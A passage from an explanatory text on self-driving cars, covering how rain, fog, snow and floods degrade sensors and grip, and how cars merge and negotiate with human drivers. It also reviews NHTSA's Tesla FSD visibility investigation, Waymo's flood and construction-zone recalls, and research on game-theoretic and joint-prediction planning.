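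Whether a dense map is worth its cost depends on the place. Daniela Rus, who directed the MIT laboratory behind MapLite, said that the need for such maps "limits the places where self-driving cars can operate". Teddy Ort, who led the work, still expected cars to make some use of them in cities. On present evidence, it seems right to use dense maps in cities but not on quiet unpaved roads. A city map serves many trips, and a wrong guess about a lane there can put a car in the path of a bus. A quiet unpaved road may never carry enough traffic to justify the cost of a map, and lower speeds give the sensors more time. But a few kilometres of successful tests are weak evidence that a car can drive on such roads unsupervised.

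## Rain, fog, snow and floods

Overnight snow can hide the road markings on a city street. Bad weather also shortens the distance at which sensors can detect things and reduces the tyres' grip. A car can manage either problem alone by slowing down a little, but the combination is much worse because a car that takes longer to stop has to detect obstacles from further away.

### What weather does to the sensors

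Fog consists of water droplets roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across. Each scatters a little light, so a beam loses the same fraction of its strength every metre. After a distance R, the fraction left is exp(−αR), where α depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the sky falls to 2 percent. By this definition, α is about 0.039 per metre when visibility is 100 metres.

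A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is:

exp(−2αR)

At 50 metres this is exp(−3.9), so the sensor receives about 2 percent of the light that would return in clear air. At 100 metres it receives 0.04 percent. Even in clear air, an echo weakens with the square of the distance. With both effects combined, a lidar that can just detect an object 200 metres away in clear air would detect it at only about 40 metres in this fog.

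The droplets also reflect some light back, which creates false points close to the car. Software can discard many of them. A pulse that passes through fog and then hits a vehicle produces two echoes, and the later one is usually the vehicle. Snowflakes usually appear as isolated points, so a filter can delete any point with few neighbours. But the filter may also delete a thin post or a distant pedestrian, since these may produce only a few points. Spray behind a truck is harder to filter because it can be dense enough to look solid.

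In daylight, a camera does better than lidar in fog because the light crosses the fog only once. About 14 percent of an object's contrast remains at 50 metres. Drops on the glass are a bigger problem. For the example camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drop 3 millimetres wide on glass 3 centimetres in front of the lens appears about 100 pixels wide, roughly the same as a car 18 metres away.

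Low sun can overexpose part of a camera's image. Each pixel can record only so much light, and anything brighter appears the same white, so a pale truck in front of the sun can disappear. A shorter exposure keeps the detail around the sun but turns the shaded parts of the road black.

Radar is the sensor least affected by rain, fog and snow. At 77 gigahertz its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Raindrops are closer to that size, and heavy rain, at 25 millimetres an hour, removes about 40 percent of the echo from an object 100 metres away. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens the range by only about a tenth. Wet snow caked on the bumper can still block a radar, and radar cannot detect painted lines or the colour of a traffic signal in any weather.

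Snow on the ground causes trouble even in clear weather. Ploughed banks change the shapes that a self-driving car tries to match to its detailed map. Even if the car locates itself correctly, other drivers may be following ruts that straddle two lanes, and a car that keeps exactly to the mapped lane could be in their way.

### Stopping and turning with less grip

The greatest braking force a car's tyres can produce is μmg, where m is the car's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, so the shortest stopping distance from speed v is:

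v² / (2μg)

At 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour), a car needs about 29 metres to brake to a stop on good asphalt with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7. On packed snow with a μ of 0.2, it needs about 102 metres, and better software cannot shorten that distance.

Suppose the car can detect an obstacle only 40 metres ahead, like the lidar in fog, and takes half a second to react. It can stop in time from about 45 miles an hour on the asphalt, but only from 26 on the snow. Friction also limits the car's speed on a curve of radius r to √(μgr). For a radius of 50 metres, that is 41 miles an hour on the asphalt and 22 on the snow.

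A car needs the friction coefficient μ to choose the right speed, but it cannot measure μ from a distance. The tyres' behaviour shows how much grip is available only when they are close to skidding. If a car brakes at 1 m/s² without skidding, its software can conclude only that μ is at least 0.1. The software can also use the air temperature, the look of the surface and reports of skids from other cars in the fleet, but these may all miss ice on one shaded bridge.

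Standing water can remove nearly all of a tyre's grip at high speed. If the tyre cannot push the water aside fast enough, a wedge of water lifts it off the road, which is called aquaplaning. A rule of thumb from NASA's research on aircraft tyres is that aquaplaning starts at a speed, in miles an hour, of 10.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in pounds per square inch. For a car tyre at 32 pounds per square inch, that is just under 60 miles an hour. Worn tread makes aquaplaning more likely.

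### Tests in rain and other bad weather

In 2021 AAA published tests of driver assistance in simulated rain, using four 2020-model cars. Its engineers mounted a water tank in each car and sprayed the windscreen in front of the camera. When the cars approached a stationary vehicle at 25 miles an hour, automatic emergency braking failed to prevent a collision in 17 percent of the runs. At 35 miles an hour it failed in 33 percent. In the lane-keeping tests, the cars strayed over the lane markings 69 percent of the time.

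AAA wetted only the windscreen, so the results show how rain affects the camera but not the tyres. In real rain the cars would also have needed longer to stop. But these systems are old, and newer cameras and software may do much better.

Researchers now test detection software on recordings of real weather. K-Radar, a South Korean dataset, contains camera, lidar and radar recordings made in clear weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. In 2025 Paek and Kong reported results on it for a network that weights each sensor's data by how useful they are in each part of the scene. A detection counted if the network's box around a vehicle and the annotator's box shared at least half of the volume they covered together. The network's average precision, a measure that penalises both missed vehicles and false detections, was 73.6 percent. It rose to 87.2 percent when only the boxes' outlines seen from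 above had to match. The higher figure is probably the better guide, because the outline matters more than the height for avoiding a collision. Even so, a system that misses or misplaces vehicles this often in single recordings would need to combine many recordings before it could drive.

### When the software does not notice that its cameras are blinded

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

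NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software had not recognised common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of similar crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

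Recognising a blinded camera is hard because software that only searches for objects returns the same result for a patch of image washed out by the sun as for a patch of empty road, finding no car in either. The software needs a separate check, such as whether lane lines that should be visible 80 metres ahead still are. This check must be strict enough to catch the dangerous cases, but not so strict that it sounds an alert on every hazy morning and drivers learn to ignore it.

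A 2024 Tesla update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to the company. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any studies of their effect on drivers. The letter also lists public statements that could have given drivers a different impression of the system, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

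Tesla began work on better detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the effect of glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements before they are processed into an ordinary picture. This could recover detail in very bright areas, as long as the light does not exceed what the pixels can measure. It would help much less in fog or dust, because too little light from the object reaches the camera.

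On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents to examine. In its July letter, the agency demanded information from Tesla, including the distances at which the company's sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including the one about that document.

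Nine crashes among millions of cars do not establish a crash rate, and there may have been more. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The evidence is stronger on how the system failed. It gave drivers, who are supposed to take over when it fails, little or no warning that the cameras could not see.

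### The car that drove into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The speed limit there was 40 miles an hour. The report describes the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable.

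A car should slow down for most water on a road rather than stop, because most of it is shallow. Stopping for every puddle would block traffic and might cause a rear-end collision. The correct response depends on depth, but the car's sensors mostly measure the surface. A laser beam from a sensor 2 metres up meets water 30 metres ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees. About two-thirds of the light bounces off, away from the car, and the water absorbs or scatters most of the rest. Radar waves do not reach the bottom either, and a camera cannot capture it through muddy water.

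A detailed map could help a car estimate the depth of floodwater if it stored the height of the road. Still water has a level surface, so if the road at the water's edge is 60 centimetres higher than at the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom is 60 centimetres deep. This works only if the sensors locate the edge accurately and the flood has not washed the road away. People judge the depth by kerbs, fence posts and how far the water comes up other cars, and they often misjudge it too.

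A small increase in water depth can make a car lose grip or float. If a car weighs 2 tonnes and its underside covers 8 square metres, every 10 centimetres of water above the floor pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of 800 kilograms. If no water gets in, the car floats when the water is 25 centimetres above the floor. With the floor 18 centimetres above the road, the total depth is 43 centimetres. The tyres lose grip before the car floats. In 33 centimetres of water, they press on the road with only 40 percent of their usual force, while the current pushes against the side of the car.

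On the day of the incident, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This interim remedy did not improve how the cars judged water depth. The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, all of which had received the interim remedy. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

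Public warnings could have supplied some of the missing information. According to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect allows vehicle to*, two flash flood warnings were in force around San Antonio that day, and gauges recorded water rising rapidly in low-lying areas. But a warning covers a wide area, so a car cannot use it to determine which dip in the road has flooded.

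### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Weather is central to a long dispute about which sensors self-driving cars need. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Everyone agrees that a car needs cameras, because road signs, signals and markings are designed to be seen. Supporters of using only cameras argue that people drive by sight alone and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car sold. They also argue that software can handle fog as a careful driver does, by slowing down.

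They also argue that extra sensors can do harm. Musk said in 2025 that disagreements between sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them. The problem is real. Early radars, for example, could not tell a bridge from a stopped car. But the car can also respond to a disagreement by slowing down, as it can when a map and a camera disagree. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead in fog and the camera shows nothing, slowing down for a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds. A car with only cameras would have no reason to slow for that vehicle.

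Matching human drivers is a low target in fog, where they often drive too fast and crash, so the comparison with them is weaker there than elsewhere. Cost is a better argument against adding sensors, but it applies mainly to private cars, since a driverless taxi can spread the price of its sensors over thousands of paid trips.

Adding sensors helps less than its supporters sometimes claim. Errors in different sensors can be correlated, as they can between maps and cameras, and fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Radar helps most in fog, while lidar helps more at night and in glare. Better sensing would not have kept the car in San Antonio out of the water, because it detected the water and still drove in.

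NHTSA's investigation has not settled whether cameras alone are enough. It alleges that FSD fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, a defect Tesla might be able to fix without adding a sensor. A supervised car with only cameras could be acceptable if it reliably slowed down or alerted the driver in time, but the nine crashes suggest that FSD did not. A driverless car has nobody to alert, and at motorway speeds it must detect a stopped vehicle from 100 metres or more, so leaving out the sensor that works best in fog is hard to justify.

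### Staying off the road

A driverless taxi company can also suspend service in bad weather, as Waymo has done repeatedly. Weather is part of a system's operating domain, and a Level 4 system is supposed to stop at the limits of that domain. Waymo closed its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 during a flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas Due to Flash Flood*). In May 2026 it paused service in Atlanta while it updated its detection of flooded roads, and in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms (Tolomia, 2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that in the short term a pause was "the responsible and right thing to do" (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

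It is hard to decide when to pause a robotaxi service for a storm. On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026 after* (2026). One car blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled at a different junction. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, reported that several cars caused traffic jams. Stopping at the edge of floodwater is safer for the car than driving in, but it can hold up buses and ambulances.

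Five days later, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service before the weather arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecast storms and unusually high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the company was following the same advice as human drivers. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the pause had no end date. It fell in Thanksgiving week, when many people travel.

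This caution makes a transport service less reliable. If it closes for ten days a year, it is available 97 percent of the time, but it is missing on the days when walking and cycling are least practical. Human taxi drivers decide individually whether to go out, so some usually keep working, whereas a company that pauses its service takes all its cars off the road at once. A nurse who has to reach a hospital in a storm therefore needs another way to get there, and a city that wants to replace a bus route with driverless taxis needs backup transport.

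Pausing service in severe weather is practical where such weather is rare. In 2025 Waymo announced plans for services in Denver and Detroit, where snow is common in winter, and it tested its cars on snowy roads in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. If a service in either city closed on 40 snowy days, it would lose 11 percent of the year, nearly all of it in one season. Such a service has to drive on ordinary snow and pause only for blizzards and ice.

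Instead of pausing service completely, a company can lower its cars' speeds, avoid steep hills or keep the cars off roads that tend to flood. The San Antonio remedy restricted flood-prone roads. This approach keeps most of a city open to the cars, but the company has to know in advance where water will collect, and a drain blocked by leaves can flood a street that has never flooded before.

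## Merging and negotiating with other drivers

A taxi company can keep its self-driving cars off the road in a storm, but they have to deal with human drivers whenever they go out. Unlike fog or worn paint, a driver in the next lane reacts to the car, and may brake, speed up or wave depending on what it does. The software's prediction of that driver and its plan for the car therefore depend on each other.

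### One merge in numbers

Suppose a car on a slip road is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and has to join a lane moving at 28 m/s (63 mph). Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 4 seconds to match the traffic's speed and covers 96 metres. The traffic covers 112 metres in the same time, so the car should aim for a space that is 16 metres behind it when it starts to accelerate.

Traffic engineers use the term "gap acceptance" for the decision to take or refuse a space. To leave one second on each side, a merging car needs a space of 61 metres, with 28 metres in front, 28 metres behind and 5 metres for the car itself. In a lane carrying 2,200 cars an hour, the figure that planners in the 1990s assumed for human drivers, the average space is only about 41 metres. Most spaces are therefore too short unless another driver makes room.

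Suppose the space is 53 metres long. If the driver behind slows at 1 m/s² during those 4 seconds, the space grows by 8 metres to the required 61. If that driver accelerates at the same rate instead, the space shrinks to 45 metres. The merging car then has only 12 metres behind it, and the car behind is closing at 4 metres a second, so they will collide in 3 seconds if neither reacts.

Whether a driver makes room for a merging car depends partly on how that car moves and signals. An indicator and steady acceleration give the driver a reason to let it in, but if the car slows down on the slip road, the driver will probably assume that it is going to wait.

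Waiting also makes the merge much harder. A car that stops at the end of the slip road needs 14 seconds to get back to 28 metres a second, and the traffic gains 196 metres on it in that time. To keep a one-second margin, it can pull out only if the nearest vehicle behind is at least 224 metres away, a distance the traffic covers in 8 seconds.

### Predicting first and planning second

Self-driving software has traditionally handled other vehicles in a fixed order:

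1. It detects each vehicle and measures its position and speed.
2. It predicts where each one will go over the next few seconds.
3. It marks the areas they might occupy as blocked.
4. It looks for a path through whatever is left.

The software's prediction of other drivers' movements in the second step does not depend on the path it chooses in the fourth, so it treats those drivers as moving obstacles that won't react to the car. This works well in light traffic, where the car can stay out of everyone's way.

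In dense traffic, the blocked areas grow until they cover the whole lane. Suppose the software allows for each driver speeding up or slowing down by 1 m/s². After 4 seconds, a vehicle could be 8 metres ahead of or behind its expected position, and after 6.4 seconds, about 20 metres. In the full lane described above, the vehicles' front bumpers are 46 metres apart, so by then the blocked areas touch and the software finds no space in the lane. It gets the same result each time it repeats the calculation, so the car never moves.

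### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA's desert races had kept moving traffic away from the competitors. Its Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007, was the first large test of driverless cars among other vehicles. Eleven robots drove around a former air base in Victorville, California, alongside human-driven Ford saloons. Each robot had to cover 60 miles and obey California's traffic code, and a person in a following car could pause it by radio. Six finished, according to Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money*.

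*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by members of both teams, lists seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race. MIT's car, Talos, had two of the close calls for the same reason. At a junction, its software calculated how soon each approaching vehicle would arrive. When a vehicle stopped, that time became infinite and Talos set off. Both times, the other robot stopped only briefly and then set off too.

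Talos collided with Cornell's car, Skynet, as the two turned onto the main circuit. Skynet's software had detected an obstacle that did not exist, so the car stopped in the junction, reversed and stopped again. Talos came up from behind and began to drive round it. Skynet then moved forward at about 1.5 metres a second. Talos's software treated anything slower than 3 metres a second as stationary, because walls and parked cars could seem to move slowly as its own viewpoint changed. It predicted that Skynet would stay still, so Talos turned across Skynet's path to line up with its exit lane. The software detected that its path was blocked only about half a second before the impact. Both cars had minor scrapes and went on to finish.

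Skynet's software had ignored Talos as well, because Talos was outside the lane boundaries Skynet was using. Fletcher and colleagues also blame Talos's planner for prioritizing its lane limits over its distance from Skynet. The road was one-way at that point, so Talos could safely have swung wider.

Better sensors can track slow vehicles more reliably, but would not have solved the whole problem. The stopped Skynet looked much like a parked car to Talos, but a person who had just watched a car reverse in a junction would expect it to move again. Earlier in the race, a DARPA driver had mounted the kerb to avoid passing in front of Skynet, even though Skynet was on pause. After the race, DARPA reported that its traffic drivers could not make eye contact with the robots, so they had watched the robots' front wheels to judge what the robots would do.

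### The freezing robot problem

In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop, according to a New York Times report quoted by The Week. It kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward. *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes a magazine profile in which Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team and then Google's project, explains that the car did not nose into the junction while the previous car was still crossing it, as people do. Thrun called this nudging "a kind of communication".

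Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, analysed a similar failure in robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The obvious explanation is that vague predictions cause the software to treat a lot of space as blocked, in which case better predictions should free the robot.

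Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with why the robot freezes. Even if the software knew exactly where each person would walk without the robot there, it would find no way past three people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder in a corridor, although they would probably step aside. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman concluded that a robot which ignores this cooperation will always freeze if the crowd is dense enough. The same applies to the merge. However accurately the software predicts the movements of cars 41 metres apart, it will not find a 61-metre space unless it allows for a driver making one.

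Their remedy was to predict everyone's path at once, including the robot's own. The software gives each combination of paths a score proportional to:

(probability of each path taken separately) × (1 − α·exp(−d / 2h²)) for every pair at every moment

Here d is the distance between two people, or between a person and the robot; h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is 1 metre, the second factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot and 0.95 for two people 3 metres apart. In the best combinations, everyone bends their path a little. The robot follows its own path from the best combination and repeats the calculation as people move.

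In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this with a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. Over about three months, the team recorded 488 attempts to cross 6 metres of floor. They counted an attempt as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, at which point an operator stopped the robot.

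The robot was unsafe in 63 percent of attempts when its software predicted each person separately, often because it tried to creep along the walls. With joint prediction, the figure fell to 19 percent, or 28 percent with a cruder model of where each person was heading, so modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well. A very cautious planner was never unsafe, but it could not get through crowds of more than 0.55 people per square metre.

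These results probably overstate how well the method would work for driving. The operator walked close to the robot, which may have made people more careful, and a car travelling at 28 metres a second cannot move aside as quickly as a pedestrian. Joint planning also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017) calculated in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that the number of random samples needed to cover every combination grows as 2²ⁿᵀ, for n people and T time steps. For five people and ten steps, that is about 10³⁰, so practical software can examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

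### Driving as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used it to plan around a driver's likely response. The software chooses the car's actions u_R to maximise:

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*), where u_H* is the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

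R_R is a score of how well things turn out for the car, R_H is the same for the human driver, x is the current position and speed of both, and u_H is the human's actions. For each plan the car could follow, the software works out the driver's best response and scores the plan assuming the driver will make it. R_H is a weighted sum of quantities such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the lane. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and looked for the weights that best explained how they drove.

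When merging, software that treats the driver behind as an obstacle waits for them to pass and joins behind. Sadigh and colleagues found that their planner instead merged in front, because it predicted that the driver would brake. At a junction, it signalled the other driver to go first by reversing slightly, which nobody had programmed it to do. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could inch forward to find out whether the other driver was paying attention.

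This approach assumes the car leads and the other driver follows. That is optimistic, because a driver looking at a phone will not respond to the car's plan, and a determined driver may expect the car to give way.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, dropped the leader. Their software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. It also allows some drivers to be more generous than others. Each driver maximises:

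cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

An angle φ of 0 degrees describes a driver who cares only about their own reward, and 45 degrees describes one who gives both drivers' rewards equal weight. Suppose making room lowers the reward of the driver behind by 1 unit and raises the merging driver's by 3. The driver behind yields if φ is above about 18 degrees, where the weighted total becomes positive. The total is −1 at 0 degrees and about +1.4 at 45 degrees.

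The software estimates the angle φ by predicting a path for each of several values and comparing those paths with the driver's actual one. Schwarting and colleagues tested it on recordings of 92 merges on a congested American highway. In one, the driver already in the lane at first refused to leave enough room, dropped back about three seconds later, and closed the gap again after the merge. The software's estimate of φ rose and fell accordingly.

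The method reduced the average squared error in predicted position by 25 percent compared with treating other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Squaring exaggerates the gain, and the typical error in metres fell by only about 13 percent. Most of the improvement came from estimating φ. When every driver was assumed to be selfish, the game alone reduced the squared error by 5 percent.

The estimate of φ may also come too late, because generous and selfish drivers behave alike until two cars get in each other's way. In a simulated merge, the estimate became reliable only as the car approached the end of its lane, when it had few choices left. The team tested its left turns across oncoming traffic only in simulation, and told VentureBeat (2019) that the system was not yet robust enough for public roads. Computing time is another obstacle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated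 Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes the calculations needed to find a Nash equilibrium as long and complex, although Schwarting and colleagues shortened them by accepting a locally optimal solution.

### Learning to predict drivers together

A neural network can learn from recordings how drivers affect each other, without a formula for their motives, but it needs to predict their paths jointly. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together and each is equally likely to go first. Software that predicts them separately gives each a 50 percent chance of going. Multiplying these chances implies that both will go 25 percent of the time and both will wait another 25 percent. In practice, one car usually goes and the other waits, and a joint prediction can split nearly all the probability between the two possible orders.

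Some researchers combine learning with the game approach. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) models each driver as weighing their own reward against the average reward of nearby vehicles, so it can represent a driver who slows to let someone in. Other researchers train planners by self-play, in which copies of the software drive against each other.

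Other drivers' reactions can also reveal things the car's sensors miss. If the cars in the next lane stop, a human driver may infer that a hidden pedestrian is crossing. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of the field, researchers have built this inference into self-driving software.

Public tests of joint prediction are a poor measure of how well a car would merge. Software usually has to predict the next few seconds of a recording, and its score depends on how close the prediction is to what happened. The recorded drivers cannot react to the car, so a network can score well without having learned how they would respond if the car pulled out in front of them.

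### Merges and turns in driverless service

Waymo's experience on freeways is limited evidence about merging. According to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, the company suspended its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore it in July. Construction zones were also behind California's ban in November. In Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), experts wonder why the roads that were supposed to be easiest seem to be the hardest.

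Merging does not appear to have caused either withdrawal. Every freeway trip includes at least one merge, so the cars presumably manage most of them. But companies rarely publish how often a car misses its merge, how long it waits to merge, or how often it forces the driver behind to brake hard. Crash records don't include braking that avoids a collision.

The same gap in the evidence affects unprotected left turns, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Schwarting and colleagues cited a 2018 report that Waymo still struggled with these turns. Waymo's driverless taxis now make them in ordinary city traffic, which is clear progress, but a company can choose routes that avoid the hardest ones.

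In a recent incident on 6 November, a Waymo robotaxi edged towards a gap beside police vehicles that were holding back traffic, then hesitated while officers closed the gap, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

### What caution and assertiveness cost

Caution costs more time as traffic gets heavier. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second and nobody yields, a driver who needs a gap of T seconds waits on average:

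(exp(qT) − qT − 1) / q

With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, a driver who needs a 6-second gap waits about 13 seconds, while a car that requires an 8-second gap waits about 32. With 1,800 cars an hour, the waits rise to about 32 and 99 seconds. Two extra seconds of margin barely matter on a quiet road but can hold up a queue on a busy one.

A cautious car may also surprise the driver behind it. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving car in 57 percent of cases. They attribute many of these crashes to unexpected behaviour by the car. The figure is old, and without a comparison with ordinary cars on the same streets, it does not show how much hesitation contributed.

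Some of that braking was also right. *Google’s Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*, a 2015 New York Times article reprinted by Rear View Safety, describes a Google car that slowed for a pedestrian and was struck from behind. The pedestrian was unhurt, and a dented bumper matters much less than an injured pedestrian. The case therefore doesn't fit a remark about such cars by Donald Norman, a design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, that "the real problem is that the car is too safe", quoted in MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015).

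Drivers who learn that a driverless taxi will always brake may also take advantage of it by cutting in front. According to Caltech, Trautman noticed that passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose but began to harass one that paused.

An assertive car shifts some of the risk onto people who have not agreed to it. If it pulls out expecting the driver behind to brake, and that driver is distracted or on ice, people in both cars may be hurt. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the plans produced by her group's method as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The safety is limited to "many settings" because it depends on whether the car can still back out of an assertive move.

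At a four-way stop, a self-driving car has little reason to wait indefinitely, because a car creeping forward at walking pace can stop within a metre or so if nobody gives way. On a slip road, it can indicate, match the traffic's speed and watch whether the driver behind drops back before it crosses the line. Stopping from 28 metres a second at 5 m/s² takes about 78 metres, so it has to decide while at least that much road remains. A left turn across fast traffic allows much less room for error, since a car that has started to turn may be stuck in front of an oncoming vehicle. It should turn only if the gap is already long enough or the oncoming driver has visibly slowed down, even if the drivers behind lose patience.

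## Work zones, police directions and emergency scenes

Drivers negotiating a merge share the same rules about lanes and signals. A police officer waving traffic through a red light overrides one of those rules, as does a row of cones across an open lane or a school bus with its stop arm out. The car then has to obey a person or a temporary object instead of the lane markings, the signals and its detailed map.

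A self-driving car has to recognise who or what has authority before it can obey. A high-visibility vest does not prove authority, because cyclists and parking attendants wear them too. An officer's arm also looks small in a camera image. For the example camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an arm 10 centimetres wide is 5 pixels across at 20 metres and 2 pixels across at 50 metres.

The car also has to infer what the person wants. A wave may be meant for a driver in the next lane, and the right response to flashing police lights depends on where the patrol car is and what it is doing. If it is coming up from behind, drivers should pull over. If it is parked on the shoulder, they should move over a lane and pass it slowly. If it is weaving across the lanes ahead, they should not pass it.

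Finally, the car has to remember the officer's instruction. A traffic light stays in place and keeps showing its colour, but an officer may turn away, or a bus may block the car's view of the officer.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Knutsson (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, reports that Waymo began taking the public onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, reports that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

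That made 13 entries in just over five weeks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, was a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect that the company fixes by changing software. The first cars received the new software on 16 June and the last by 29 June. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, although press reports put the return in July.

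The cars kept entering closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In those three, the cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

In a traffic break, the California Highway Patrol drives a patrol car slowly from side to side across all the lanes with its lights on, so that nobody can pass. This opens up a stretch of empty road ahead, where a crew can clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo car that Potter described came up behind a traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. Potter gives the date as 6 November, but Rivers places the attempt one day after the Burlingame entries, which would make it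 10 November.

California's order took effect on 11 November. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the Department of Motor Vehicles, told KQED that the traffic break and the construction-zone entries had contributed to it. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country on 18 November, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. The next day it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the same ones, since that is the whole driverless fleet.

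The table shows these recalls along with an earlier one about school buses.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling drivers to stop | Installed by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Installed by 29 June 2026; more entries from October |
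| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None by the end of November; freeway driving suspended |
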